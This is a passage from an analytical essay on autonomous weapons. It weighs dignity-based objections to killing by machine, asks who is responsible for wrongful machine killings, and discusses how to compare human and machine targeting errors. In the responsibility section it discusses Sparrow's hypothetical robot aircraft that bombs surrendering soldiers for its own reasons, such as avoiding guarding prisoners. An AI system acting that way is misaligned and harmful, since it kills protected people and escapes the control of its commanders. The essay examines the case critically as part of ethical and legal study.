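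Many people would then see no reason to object. Heyns still would, because he is also concerned about people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. Even when the machine correctly identifies an enemy soldier, the soldier dies because a machine chose him. Heyns thinks this is wrong in itself, even if fully autonomous weapons targeted far better than humans and saved a very large number of lives.

In his 2013 report, Heyns called the question of whether machines should decide whom to kill "an overriding consideration" that no level of competence can outweigh. He supported a negative answer by pointing out that people let machines help umpire sports matches but not decide court cases. He added that legal systems avoid trying people in their absence, which suggests that grave decisions call for contact between people.

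These habits could simply reflect doubts about whether machines are good enough. In the 2017 article, Heyns tries to rule out this explanation by imagining a computer whose rulings lawyers can't tell from a judge's. He suggests that we still would not accept justice from it. A reader who would accept its rulings, at least on parking fines, has no reason yet to share his conclusion about weapons.

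Heyns argues that the right to life protects a dignified life and not just biological survival. He draws on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which explicitly states a right to dignity, unlike the European Convention on Human Rights. A soldier who may lawfully be killed has lost part of his protection, but in Heyns's view he keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity.

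### How much human control Heyns requires

Heyns does not object to all autonomous weapons. In 2013, when some critics already wanted a blanket ban, he called for a panel of experts and for national moratoria on testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. He put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use them.

By 2017 Heyns had taken the firmer view that states should ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. He saw no special objection to weapons under such control, and thought there may even be an obligation to use them if they also target properly.

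Heyns requires less human control than O'Connell or Asaro do. He holds that a person must deliberate somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily about every release of force. He thinks even programming the weapon could conceivably be enough, if someone has the means and the time to override it.

In one of Heyns's examples, an enemy commander is in a building with civilians and valuable computers. An army could flatten the building or send in a weapon that finds and attacks only the commander. Heyns thinks people could have meaningful control over this weapon because a human chose the target, the space is confined and the strike comes soon after launch. Similarly, if an army sends robots into an area without civilians, he thinks the person who chose the area made the decision about distinguishing combatants from civilians.

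By this standard, MacIntosh's gun on an aircraft carrier is probably acceptable, and the autonomous weapon that the commander sends against one gun battery in the jamming case may be too. Heyns and MacIntosh clearly disagree about a weapon that searches for targets across a wide area for a long time, or a machine that decides whether anyone has to die. Many cases between these are hard to classify because, as Heyns admits, it is very uncertain what meaningful control requires.

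### What people mean by dignity

Objections based on dignity combine several complaints, one of which is that the weapon treats a person as a data point. Heyns says it literally reduces its targets to the 0s and 1s of digital code, so that one person's death is indistinguishable from the next. Human rights, he argues, require us to take people seriously as separate and irreplaceable individuals. His 2013 report repeats a comparison of the weapons to pest control. The philosopher Leonard Kahn illustrates the comparison with the example of a university that sends an autonomous robot to exterminate disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building. Few people would mind, but many would if the building contained human beings instead.

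Heyns also objects that a machine cannot grasp what death is. He wrote in 2013 that "machines lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He accepts that some humans fail to understand the importance of life too, but he thinks machines by their nature never can.

A person under attack by a machine also has nobody to appeal to. Heyns knows that soldiers in modern war can rarely plead with whoever is about to kill them. He thinks the possibility of pleading still matters, even to people who are never attacked, because hope is an important part of human life. This objection resembles the argument about mercy, but it concerns the target's situation rather than the lives that mercy might save.

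Finally, Heyns is concerned for the dignity of the society that kills. He holds that dignity includes making moral choices and taking responsibility for them, and that people give up some of that dignity when machines kill in their name. In 2013 he wrote that a human must "internalize" the cost of each life lost. He pointed out that leaders who had made the central military decisions of the world wars later founded the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. In 2017 he added that if machines do the killing, individuals will have less incentive to prevent wars.

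The historical evidence for this is weak. The generation that fought the First World War also suffered its consequences, and the next world war began twenty-one years after the first ended. Fear of nuclear weapons may explain the long peace since 1945 at least as well. The claim about incentives is also a prediction that could turn out to be false, but evidence about how often wars happen could not show that treating a person as a data point is respectful.

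Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, examines these complaints in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). She describes a paradox in how people talk about dignity. They say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that every human has a dignity nobody can take away. The usual solution distinguishes inherent dignity, which nobody can lose, from other kinds that depend on a person's standing, conduct or treatment. Killing by machine can't destroy inherent dignity, so Heyns must mean that such killing fails to respect it.

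Amanda Sharkey also reports Dieter Birnbacher's objections. Birnbacher thinks dignity belongs to individuals and not to humanity as a whole. This view casts doubt on the complaint about a society's dignity, although Heyns could restate the complaint as one about each citizen's moral agency. Birnbacher also denies that death by machine is demeaning in itself. He thinks the weapons threaten dignity mainly by making civilians live in dread, which drones and missiles can also do.

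Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, points out that merely asserting that the weapons threaten dignity begs the question. Someone who finds nothing undignified about them would need a reason to change their mind that doesn't assume the conclusion.

### Whether bombs and mines are just as undignified

A bomb has no morality or mortality either, and nobody can plead with it. It doesn't even distinguish soldiers from children, so its victims could object that it responds even less to who they are than an autonomous weapon would. The philosopher Patrick Lin raised this difficulty in testimony to the 2015 UN talks, which he adapted for Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?*. Nobody demands that a bullet, a guided missile or a war dog respect its target, because none of them is capable of moral reflection. Lin suspects that demanding this of a robot is a category mistake.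 He adds that few soldiers think about the moral worth of the person they are shooting at, and that some act out of hatred.

Lin suggests that the people who design and deploy the weapon could do the reflecting instead of the machine. This answers the objection that a machine doesn't understand death, provided that a human who does has thought about the attack. The target still has no one to appeal to, but the same is true of a missile's target.

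Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, tests two accounts of dignity in a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, written in a personal capacity. The first, which comes from Kant, holds that humans have unconditional value because they can govern themselves. An autonomous weapon that kills people against their will interferes with their ability to do so, but so does an air strike. The second holds that dignity is a high rank all humans share, so being killed by something of lower rank is an insult. Pop finds this odd because it implies that a virus violates the dignity of everyone it kills. She recommends dropping the concept from the debate until people agree on what it means.

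Her virus example is incomplete because nobody sends a virus to kill a patient. If somebody did, we could ask whether sending it showed contempt for the patient. Heyns can likewise say that the people who send autonomous weapons insult those the weapons kill. But people also send bombs, so this reply makes it harder to distinguish autonomous weapons from bombs.

In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, whatever one person does to another must express an attitude to him as a person. If the robot does the killing, this relationship between people is missing, since in a sense nobody decides whether the target lives. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people who die. She may not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow concludes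 that anonymity alone can't make autonomous weapons disrespectful unless it also makes missiles and mines disrespectful. He notes that some people already feel uneasy about those.

Sparrow therefore relies on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse hurts nobody, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what a society believes. He thinks widespread revulsion at killing by robot shows that people see it as a similar expression of disrespect. In a response to *Robots and Respect* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory".

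Convention can explain why two weapons that kill in the same way have different meanings. But an objection based on convention lasts only as long as the convention, and a generation used to these weapons might see nothing insulting in them. Revulsion can also be misplaced. Lin mentions blood transfusions and organ transplants, which once disgusted many people. Some opponents in the 2015 survey worried about unreliability rather than disrespect.

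Heyns distinguishes autonomous weapons from bombs in a different way, by pointing out that a human deliberates before an air strike. He says that meaningful human control removes the problem of reducing people to objects. But a weapon under such control still represents its targets as 0s and 1s, doesn't know what death is, and can't hear an appeal. If human control removes the problem, these features alone can't be enough to violate dignity. Heyns must really object to the fact that no human has thought about the attack. That makes his objection more consistent, but also much closer to Asaro's.

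Mines fail this test, as Heyns would expect. He says states banned landmines partly because machines lack morality and mortality. Lin gives a simpler reason, that mines are indiscriminate.

Amanda Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too, so critics should not rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), want critics to put dignity first. They reason that if the weapons are wrong only because they can't tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons will become acceptable once they can. This gives critics a good reason to want a sound argument from dignity, but it doesn't show that they have one.

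### MacIntosh's replies

MacIntosh doubts that death by robot is bad in itself, but he argues that even if it is, inflicting it could be right. Pain is always bad, yet a person should grab a hot door knob to escape a burning building, and someone defending herself may have to hurt her attacker. This reply applies to every complaint about dignity, because it concerns only how much dignity counts.

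MacIntosh's reply to Heyns works if indignity is a harm, like pain, but not if killing by machine wrongs the victim in a way that good results can't excuse. MacIntosh's examples can't show which is true, because the person who grabs the door knob hurts only herself, and an attacker has no right not to be hurt by his victim.

His next example is a village that the militant group ISIL is about to overrun. Its only defence is an automatic sentry, and MacIntosh says the villagers should surely switch it on. Most people would agree, even if the sentry treats the attackers as data points and can't hear them plead. The example doesn't answer the complaint that a society loses its moral agency, because these villagers keep theirs. They know who is coming, judge that they need to use force, and will have to live with the result.

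For the same reason, Heyns might allow it. The sentry covers one place and acts almost at once against an enemy the villagers have identified. A sentry left running for years would be a clearer case of full autonomy, but there might then be no emergency to justify it.

MacIntosh then imagines someone about to be captured and slowly beheaded who can have a robot kill her quickly instead. He thinks she would prefer the robot, partly because no human would be there to refuse her pleas. This answers the complaint that victims have nobody to appeal to, since for some of them that would be a relief. It also casts doubt on the complaint that machines don't understand death, because a killer who understands what he is taking away and enjoys it is worse than a machine that understands nothing.

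The example doesn't answer the complaint about treating people as data points. The robot kills her at her command, so it acts on her own decision about her life, whereas an enemy soldier gives no such command. In another version, the robot determines that all hope is lost and kills her without being told to. That is closer to what worries Heyns, but it is also less clear that she would want this. In both versions the alternative is a beheading, so she could prefer being killed by the robot without finding that death dignified.

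MacIntosh answers people who still find death by robot unacceptable with the example of a drone that drops water bottles to people in the hottest part of a desert. Nobody dying of thirst would refuse the water because a machine had picked them out, so he asks why being picked out for harm should be any different.

This is a good reply to the claim that it is always degrading for a machine to classify people. But harming someone requires a justification that helping them usually doesn't. People accept lotteries for prizes but not for prison sentences. The person who gets the water also has no need to appeal to anyone, and it hardly matters whether the drone understands thirst. So the example doesn't answer the complaints about death and appeal.

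MacIntosh adds that the dignity of a murderer's victim, or of the victim's family, may require the murderer's death, and that a robot may be the only way to reach him. This gives someone who weighs dignity a reason to use the robot, but it doesn't show that killing the murderer this way respects his own dignity. It also assumes that killing him can restore someone else's dignity, which an opponent of the death penalty would deny. If he is still murdering people, protecting the next victim is a better reason to use the robot.

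The last of these cases concerns the dignity of the executioner. MacIntosh suggests that people who commit monstrous acts may forfeit any right to die by human hand, and that a decent person may suffer an indignity by having to kill them. Heyns's complaint about the society that kills points to the opposite conclusion, because he thinks people lose dignity when they stop deciding whom to kill. Both concerns could be met if a human made the decision and a machine carried it out.

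The idea of forfeiture is harder to accept. If nobody can lose inherent dignity, a terrorist has it too, which is why most people think a state may not torture torturers. Even if forfeiture is possible, it doesn't apply to an ordinary conscript, who has done nothing monstrous.

MacIntosh calls dignity "a luxury" that must sometimes give way to more urgent needs. But he concedes that an army that wants a lasting peace may do better to respect its enemy's conception of dignity, and that this might be a moral duty even if that conception is mistaken. Soldiers might then have to accept some danger that robots would have spared them. Here he comes close to Sparrow, who also allows people's beliefs about what is disrespectful to affect how an army should fight.

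### When dignity counts in favour of the machine

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argues that dignity can require using autonomous weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, while a futuristic autonomous weapon could reliably tell civilians from combatants. Kahn thinks respect for dignity permits her to use the weapon, and requires her to if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians.

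These soldiers make Kahn's case easier, just as the bad human makes MacIntosh's easier, so Kahn also considers a disciplined company that would probably respect the rules. The weapon would be less likely than even this company to attack a civilian by mistake. He concludes that the officer must use it unless there is some other reason not to. But, as with Arkin's robots, she might do even better by having a human supervise the weapon.

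Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that killing by machine expresses contempt for enemy soldiers, but replies that some violations of dignity matter far more than others. Torture, rape, enslavement, and killing or injuring civilians through careless targeting all violate what he calls basic dignity, because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. Contempt doesn't do this, since the soldier would also be dead if a human had killed him without contempt. Kahn holds, "rather dogmatically" as he says, that preventing violations of basic dignity almost always comes first.

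Someone on Heyns's side will object to Kahn's classification. By his reasoning, jeering at a condemned man on the scaffold is a minor matter because the man is about to die anyway, yet most people would call it a serious wrong. They would probably also accept the jeering if it saved a civilian's life, which suggests that Kahn is right to rank saving the civilian above avoiding the indignity, even if he understates the soldier's complaint.

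Kahn admits that the weapons his argument requires did not exist in 2022, when there were few if any settings in which a machine could be expected to tell civilians from combatants better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers. He concludes that governments should continue research on such weapons because dignity might one day require their use.

### A value to weigh or a limit on what anyone may do

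Kahn and MacIntosh treat dignity as something to weigh. In the jamming case, the crewed aircraft is expected to kill four villagers and the autonomous weapon two. Suppose the enemy keeps moving the guns, so that the weapon has to hunt for them across the district by itself and Heyns would call it fully autonomous. Suppose also that the gun crew has six members, who die whichever weapon the commander sends, and that their deaths are justified. The autonomous weapon then kills eight people by machine. If the indignity of each of those deaths is as bad as a fraction *d* of a villager's death, the harm it does is:

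2 + 8*d*

This is less than the aircraft's four if *d* is below a quarter. Someone who thinks the indignity is half as bad as death should send the aircraft, but should send the autonomous weapon if the aircraft would kill seven villagers instead of four. For anyone who weighs dignity against lives, saving enough lives would always justify using the machine.

People who treat dignity as a limit believe that no number of lives saved can justify violating it. Heyns compares killing by machine to torture, which human rights law forbids even if it would reveal where a bomb is. He also cites the German Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. Lin explains that, under the ruling, the law treated the passengers as if they were part of the aircraft and settled their deaths in advance by comparing the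 number of lives at stake.

The airliner case is an imperfect parallel because the passengers are innocent and the court was protecting them from being killed at all, whereas Heyns accepts that a human may order an enemy soldier's death. Torture is a closer parallel because it shows that there can be absolute limits on how to treat someone whom it is permissible to kill. Armies may kill an enemy soldier in battle but may never torture him, even though death is usually the greater loss.

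But torture uses extreme suffering to break a person's will, and a soldier killed by an autonomous missile may never know it was there. In that respect the killing is more like mutilating a corpse, which expresses contempt without causing the victim suffering. Few people would refuse to mutilate a corpse if that were the only way to save a village. If killing by machine is disrespectful in the way Sparrow describes, it seems that saving enough lives could outweigh the wrong. To defend an absolute limit, Heyns has to show that the absence of human deliberation is as serious as torture, and he asserts this parallel more than he argues for it.

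Heyns also distrusts hypothetical emergencies. He says the ticking-bomb scenario doesn't prove that torture is acceptable, because people are taking a position in the abstract, with no real emergency. He criticizes programming a weapon to kill in situations the programmers can only imagine for the same reason. This objection applies to MacIntosh's village example too. But a ban is also a decision about situations nobody has yet faced, and in some of them people would die because of it. Heyns could reply that a state should be slower to authorize killing in advance than to forbid it.

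Heyns doesn't always treat the limit as absolute. He calls the principle overriding in the 2013 report, but in 2017 he also says that comparing humans and machines requires a judgment about "all the costs and benefits involved", including what a dignified life requires. If he means that dignity should be weighed against other considerations, he and MacIntosh differ about how much indignity matters and what a ban would do over time, and enough saved lives could in theory change his mind. If he means that the limit is absolute, the commander must send the aircraft even though two more villagers are likely to die. Those villagers also have a right to a dignified life, and Heyns himself says that bystanders are treated as objects even more clearly than the people a weapon is aimed at.

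## Who answers for a wrongful killing by a machine

When an autonomous weapon wrongly kills someone, the victim's family will want to know who is responsible. Heyns warned in 2013 that there might be no good answer. He thought that using a weapon would be both unethical and unlawful if nobody could be responsible for what it does.

"Responsible" can mean several things. People are morally to blame if they did something wrong without a good excuse. They are usually guilty of a crime only if they meant to cause the harm or knew they would. People, companies and states can also owe compensation for harm that wasn't their fault, as when a careful manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product.

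Suppose an army has a weapon that searches a stretch of the front line and attacks enemy soldiers. In realistic tests, it spared 99 of every 100 people who were surrendering. A commander activates it in an area and for a duration that the army's testers have approved. An enemy soldier climbs out of a trench with his hands up, but smoke hides his arms and the weapon kills him. Nobody intended his death or ignored any instructions.

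Failing to recognize surrender is a likely error for such a weapon. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) calls recognizing surrender a profound and little-studied problem. In *Robots and Respect*, he calls it the main remaining obstacle to reliable targeting in limited settings, such as attacks on tanks or warships.

### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that fighting justly requires that someone can fairly take responsibility for each death. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Responsibility also matters in practice, because prosecutors can't deter war crimes if they can't identify who is responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that an accident will sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

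In Sparrow's example, a robot aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for its own reasons, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would face trial, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when a robot does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on that risk. If the machine also learns from experience, the programmers can't predict or control what it will do. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

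The commander looks like a better candidate because she chose to send the weapon. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But Sparrow argues that the more a machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for choices she didn't control.

Sparrow thinks the machine itself could be responsible only if we could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. A machine whose suffering mattered as much as a human's would be a person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone. He compares machines that aren't persons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't control them but aren't mature enough to bear responsibility. Using such machines is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

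This argument doesn't cover the weapon in the surrender case. Sparrow grants that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that can go astray, so he would presumably hold the commander responsible, as he would an artillery officer. In *Robots and Respect*, he concedes that his argument is controversial and probably depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the ability to select and attack targets. But he thinks a version of the problem arises even with a human in the loop. If a fighter pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe and the software is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

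Other writers hold whoever sends the weapon responsible, however sophisticated it is. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to Sparrow's commander, arguing that she can be to blame for the weapon's errors because she had a choice about activating it and could foresee that it might make them.

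The commander has to answer for her decision, but that doesn't show she decided wrongly. A surgeon knows that some patients will die in a risky operation. If the operation was the patient's best chance and the surgeon performed it properly, she isn't to blame for the death, though she still has to explain it to the family. The commander is in a similar position if activating the weapon was justified, except that the soldier it killed never consented to the risk.

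### When a killing is nobody's crime

O'Connell fears that the rules on using force will matter less if nobody is accountable for killings by machines. A machine can't form a criminal intention, so prosecutors would have to find a guilty human. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that they usually couldn't. Programmers and manufacturers might neither intend nor foresee the killing.

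Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known about a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had committed atrocities. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the reasoning in that trial later informed Article 86 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The doctrine doesn't cover a killing by a machine, because a machine can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Heyns also doubts that commanders will understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability.

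Prosecutors don't need this doctrine in the worst cases. A commander who launches a weapon because she knows it shoots people who surrender is guilty of the killing herself, as she would be if she had used a rifle. In *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako would also hold commanders liable for deploying weapons with serious defects they should have known about. Even under that rule, a commander whose weapon killed someone who was surrendering would be innocent if she had good test results and stayed within the approved limits.

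Kevin Jon Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so autonomous weapons are a problem only if they widen the gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. The law of war crimes mainly targets intended harm, and governments often lack the will to deal with the rest. She thinks calling an attack a "mistake" can hide failures across a whole chain of analysts, software and officers. When she wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

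Heller is right that the gap isn't new, but machines could change its size. Replacing soldiers with machines could mean that fewer surrendering men are murdered out of hatred and more are shot by accident, for example because smoke hid their surrender. There would be fewer people to punish, which is no loss if there are also fewer victims. But it is a loss if armies stop investigating because there is no suspect, since the same error could then kill others who surrender.

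### How much failure is acceptable

Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for every death. They reject Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is plainly responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that isn't competent to do it.

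This deals with machines that aren't good enough. For machines that are good enough but still fail occasionally, Simpson and Müller draw on engineering. Every engineered system has a tolerance level, meaning how reliable it ought to be, given how much harm failures would cause and who would suffer it. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five, the driver is to blame. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years brings it down, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

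Public authorities must decide how reliable an autonomous weapon has to be, engineers must make it that reliable, and commanders must use it only under the approved conditions. If they all do so, nobody is to blame for the failures that remain.

One objection is that no failure is acceptable, because civilians never agreed to the risk and the army using the weapon gets its own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians can benefit too. People who live below a new dam face the new danger that it will burst, but they are still better off if floods were more likely to kill them before it was built. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon endanger the other side's civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

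Some writers think a lower total is not enough, because some people could be harmed for the sake of everyone else's safety. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people are at risk, and add two policies of their own.

| Policy | Each person's chance of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
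| Move risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove half the people's risk and halve the rest's | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the others | 10 |
| Cut everyone's risk equally | 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Moving risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die. Simpson and Müller think nobody could justify this to those people. Removing the risk for half the people is also unequal, but everyone gains. Simpson and Müller compare this to using autonomous weapons, which would remove the risk to one side's soldiers and reduce the risk to the other side's civilians. An equal cut in risk would be fairer, but they don't think the technology can provide one.

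They discuss civilians, but their reasoning should also protect soldiers who surrender. Suppose a weapon halves civilian deaths but kills five in every 100 people who surrender, where human soldiers would have killed two. That moves risk onto a minority, so the weapon fails the test even if it saves lives overall. A regulator would have to check separately how often a weapon kills people who surrender. The weapon in the surrender case kills one in 100, which is acceptable only if human soldiers would kill more and no feasible system would kill fewer. Bo notes that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare that rate with.

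One death also can't show whether the weapon is as reliable as its tests suggested. Simpson and Müller make this point about an anti-malarial drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug is worse than it should be. If the weapon really does kill one in 100 of the surrendering people it encounters, and it encounters 40, there is about a one in three chance that it will kill at least one. To find out whether it does worse than that, the army would have to keep track of every encounter.

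The drug company may be justified in selling the drug and still owe compensation to the patients it harms. By the same reasoning, the army may owe the dead soldier's family compensation even though nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller also suggest that the law could be stricter than morality and make someone liable for every failure, because this would give armies an incentive to prevent failures.

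### Taking a small risk of disaster

MacIntosh judges the commander by what she could expect when she delegated the killing. If she knowingly gives authority to someone who is likely to commit an atrocity, she is to blame, even if the atrocity would be militarily convenient. The same applies if she uses a highly unpredictable machine. But she may take a small risk of disaster for a large enough gain, as she may with a soldier who could lose his mind, provided the violence is necessary and proportionate.

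On this view, the commander in the surrender case did nothing wrong if the attack was important enough to justify a 1% risk to each person who surrendered. But she needs a good reason to believe the 1% figure. If she never asked how the weapon had performed in tests, she could be at fault for that, even if the figure was correct.

MacIntosh would excuse some commanders whom Simpson and Müller would blame. Suppose a weapon is expected to save five civilians but has a one in 50 chance of killing a group of 100 prisoners. Using it has positive expected moral utility, with five lives saved for two expected deaths, so MacIntosh would excuse the commander. Simpson and Müller would blame the commander if the weapon put the prisoners in more danger than human soldiers would, because the civilians' gain doesn't justify that added risk.

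His test also concerns only whether to launch. If the unlikely disaster happens, the commander still has to report it and the army still has to pay the victims' families, even though launching was a reasonable gamble. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car may have done the right thing and still owe the car's owner money.

### Deciding in advance who will answer

Heyns suggests several ways to close the gap. Armies could assign responsibility before they use a weapon, or divide it among the people involved. They could also install recording devices and review the footage of every lethal attack, regardless of who died. He thinks lawmakers may need to amend the rules on command responsibility. He also thinks the law should generally rely more on the responsibility of states than on that of individuals, except where armed groups use the weapons.

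Naming an officer in advance guarantees someone to question, but it can't make her guilty of something she had no way to prevent. Bo describes studies of aviation accidents in which responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over control of the flight. According to Chomanski, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people close the responsibility gap by accepting moral responsibility for what the weapon does, which they call a "moral gambit". An officer can accept a duty to investigate, explain and put things right, but it is less clear that she can become blameworthy just by agreeing to be.

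The December draft from the UN group of government experts (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) says that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines at any stage of a weapon's life cycle. Under that rule, an army can't blame the software, but the rule doesn't identify which human should answer. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is plausible for blame, which depends on what a person could control, but a state can pay compensation for an accident that nobody controlled.

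Recordings could make machines easier to investigate than soldiers, whose memories are often unreliable. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, argues that a detailed log of what a system considered and rejected gives investigators the evidence to hold a commander to account. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that the weapons would make it easier to hold humans accountable for war crimes. In the surrender case, the footage might show the smoke and the raised hands but not why the software misread them. The army would also own the evidence. Heyns's requirement to review every attack is therefore better than waiting for complaints, and it would produce the statistics needed for Simpson and Müller's test.

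Compensation should come from the state, which chose the weapon, benefits from it and can afford to pay. Heyns doubts that suing the manufacturer would work well, because victims would often have to bring a case in a foreign country without the money to do so. Suing the state is also hard. According to the Lieber Institute post, states often have immunity, the system's design may be classified, and a machine's unpredictable acts are difficult to attribute to the state.

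*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a better account of attribution. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its armed forces, so it doesn't matter which person or machine carried out the attack. But attribution only establishes whose act it was. If the army took every feasible precaution, the killing may not have broken any rule, and the state might then owe nothing under existing law. One way to improve access to compensation is Crootof's proposal for "war torts", civil wrongs for which states rather than individuals would answer.

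Several people could have prevented the soldier's death. The engineers could have added a sensor that sees through smoke, the testers could have forbidden use in smoke, and the commander could have waited for the air to clear. O'Connell would say that a person should have been watching and able to stop the attack, though the smoke might have misled that person too. None of them is necessarily to blame, because they may have had no reason to expect this failure. Once the army has investigated it, a similar death is much more likely to be someone's fault if another commander launches the same weapon into smoke a month later.

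### Whether a gap would make a required use wrong

Suppose that, in the earlier case of the guns shelling a town, only the autonomous weapon can stop the guns and save ten people. There is a small chance that it will kill a gunner who is trying to surrender, and if it does, nobody will be to blame. If Sparrow's principle covers this weapon, the commander must let the ten people die rather than risk that one death, which is hard to accept.

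Sparrow's practical reason for the principle doesn't support such a strict conclusion. If the danger is that armies become careless when no one can be punished, the harm builds up over many attacks, and any one attack adds little. A state that must pay compensation for every wrongful death also has a reason to be careful, even if no officer goes to prison.

His reason based on respect is harder to answer, since a family can receive money without learning who decided to attack and why. But the commander can tell them. She can say that she sent the weapon to stop the guns, that she knew it sometimes failed to recognize surrender, and that she judged the risk worth taking. Her explanation gives the family most of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to, even if she did nothing wrong. A family would have a much stronger complaint if the army couldn't say who had activated the weapon or wouldn't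 release the recording.

A gap in blame doesn't by itself make it wrong to use the weapon, but it creates duties. Before using the weapon, the army has to test how it handles surrender, decide who will answer for it, arrange to record its attacks, and set money aside for victims. After a wrongful killing, the army has to investigate, tell the victim's family the truth, pay them, and fix the weapon or stop using it.

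An army might make none of these arrangements and still leave a commander with no other way to save the town. She may then be right to use the weapon, and the people who gave it to her without the arrangements are at fault. They have less excuse each time they send it out again without them, because they had time between attacks to make them.

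## Whether machines choose targets better than people do

The commander in the jamming case expects her autonomous weapon to kill two villagers and the crewed aircraft to kill four. Her duty depends on those estimates, but she would have little to base them on. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, point out that both sides of the debate ask whether machines can follow the laws of war better than soldiers, yet nobody has systematically compared the two.

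### What a fair test would measure

A person or machine that chooses targets can go wrong in two ways. One is a wrongful attack, which strikes a person or object that the attacker should have spared. The other is wrongful restraint, which spares a target that the attacker should have struck, such as guns that are shelling a town. A test that counted only wrongful attacks would give a perfect score to a weapon that never fired. Someone who values mercy could argue for counting restraint as wrongful only when other people die as a result.

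The test would count both kinds of error for a machine alone, a person alone, and a person working with a machine. All three would face the same targets in the same weather, with the same sensors and the same time to decide. If the machine has a thermal camera and the soldier has binoculars, the machine may score better only because of its camera, which would be a reason to give the soldier one too.

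Testers would also have to separate choosing a lawful target from hitting the chosen one. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank and strikes it has accurately hit the wrong target. Most published figures on AI-guided weapons are about whether they hit the chosen target.

Trabucco and Heller propose splitting each rule of war into the mental tasks it requires. Researchers would measure how well machines and soldiers do each task now, estimate how much each could improve, and then work out whether machines or soldiers would follow the rule better in each situation. In one of their examples, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To spare them, an attacker has to recognize that their clothes are not uniforms, that they wear no military insignia, that they are cutting grass rather than digging trenches, and that they are holding sickles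 rather than rifles.

A machine might be better than a soldier at telling a sickle from a rifle but worse at understanding what the person carrying it is doing. Comparing them task by task would show this difference, which a single accuracy score would hide. This method suits distinction, which means telling civilians from combatants, better than proportionality, because weighing civilian deaths against a military advantage is hard to split into tasks with right answers.

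Testing a person and a machine together matters because the result can be much better than either alone, or no better at all. Suppose a machine would wrongly attack 2% of the civilians it meets, and a soldier 5%. Each would also wrongly hold fire on 10% of the targets they should attack. If the weapon fires only when both agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, the rates become:

wrongful attacks: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

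wrongful restraint: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

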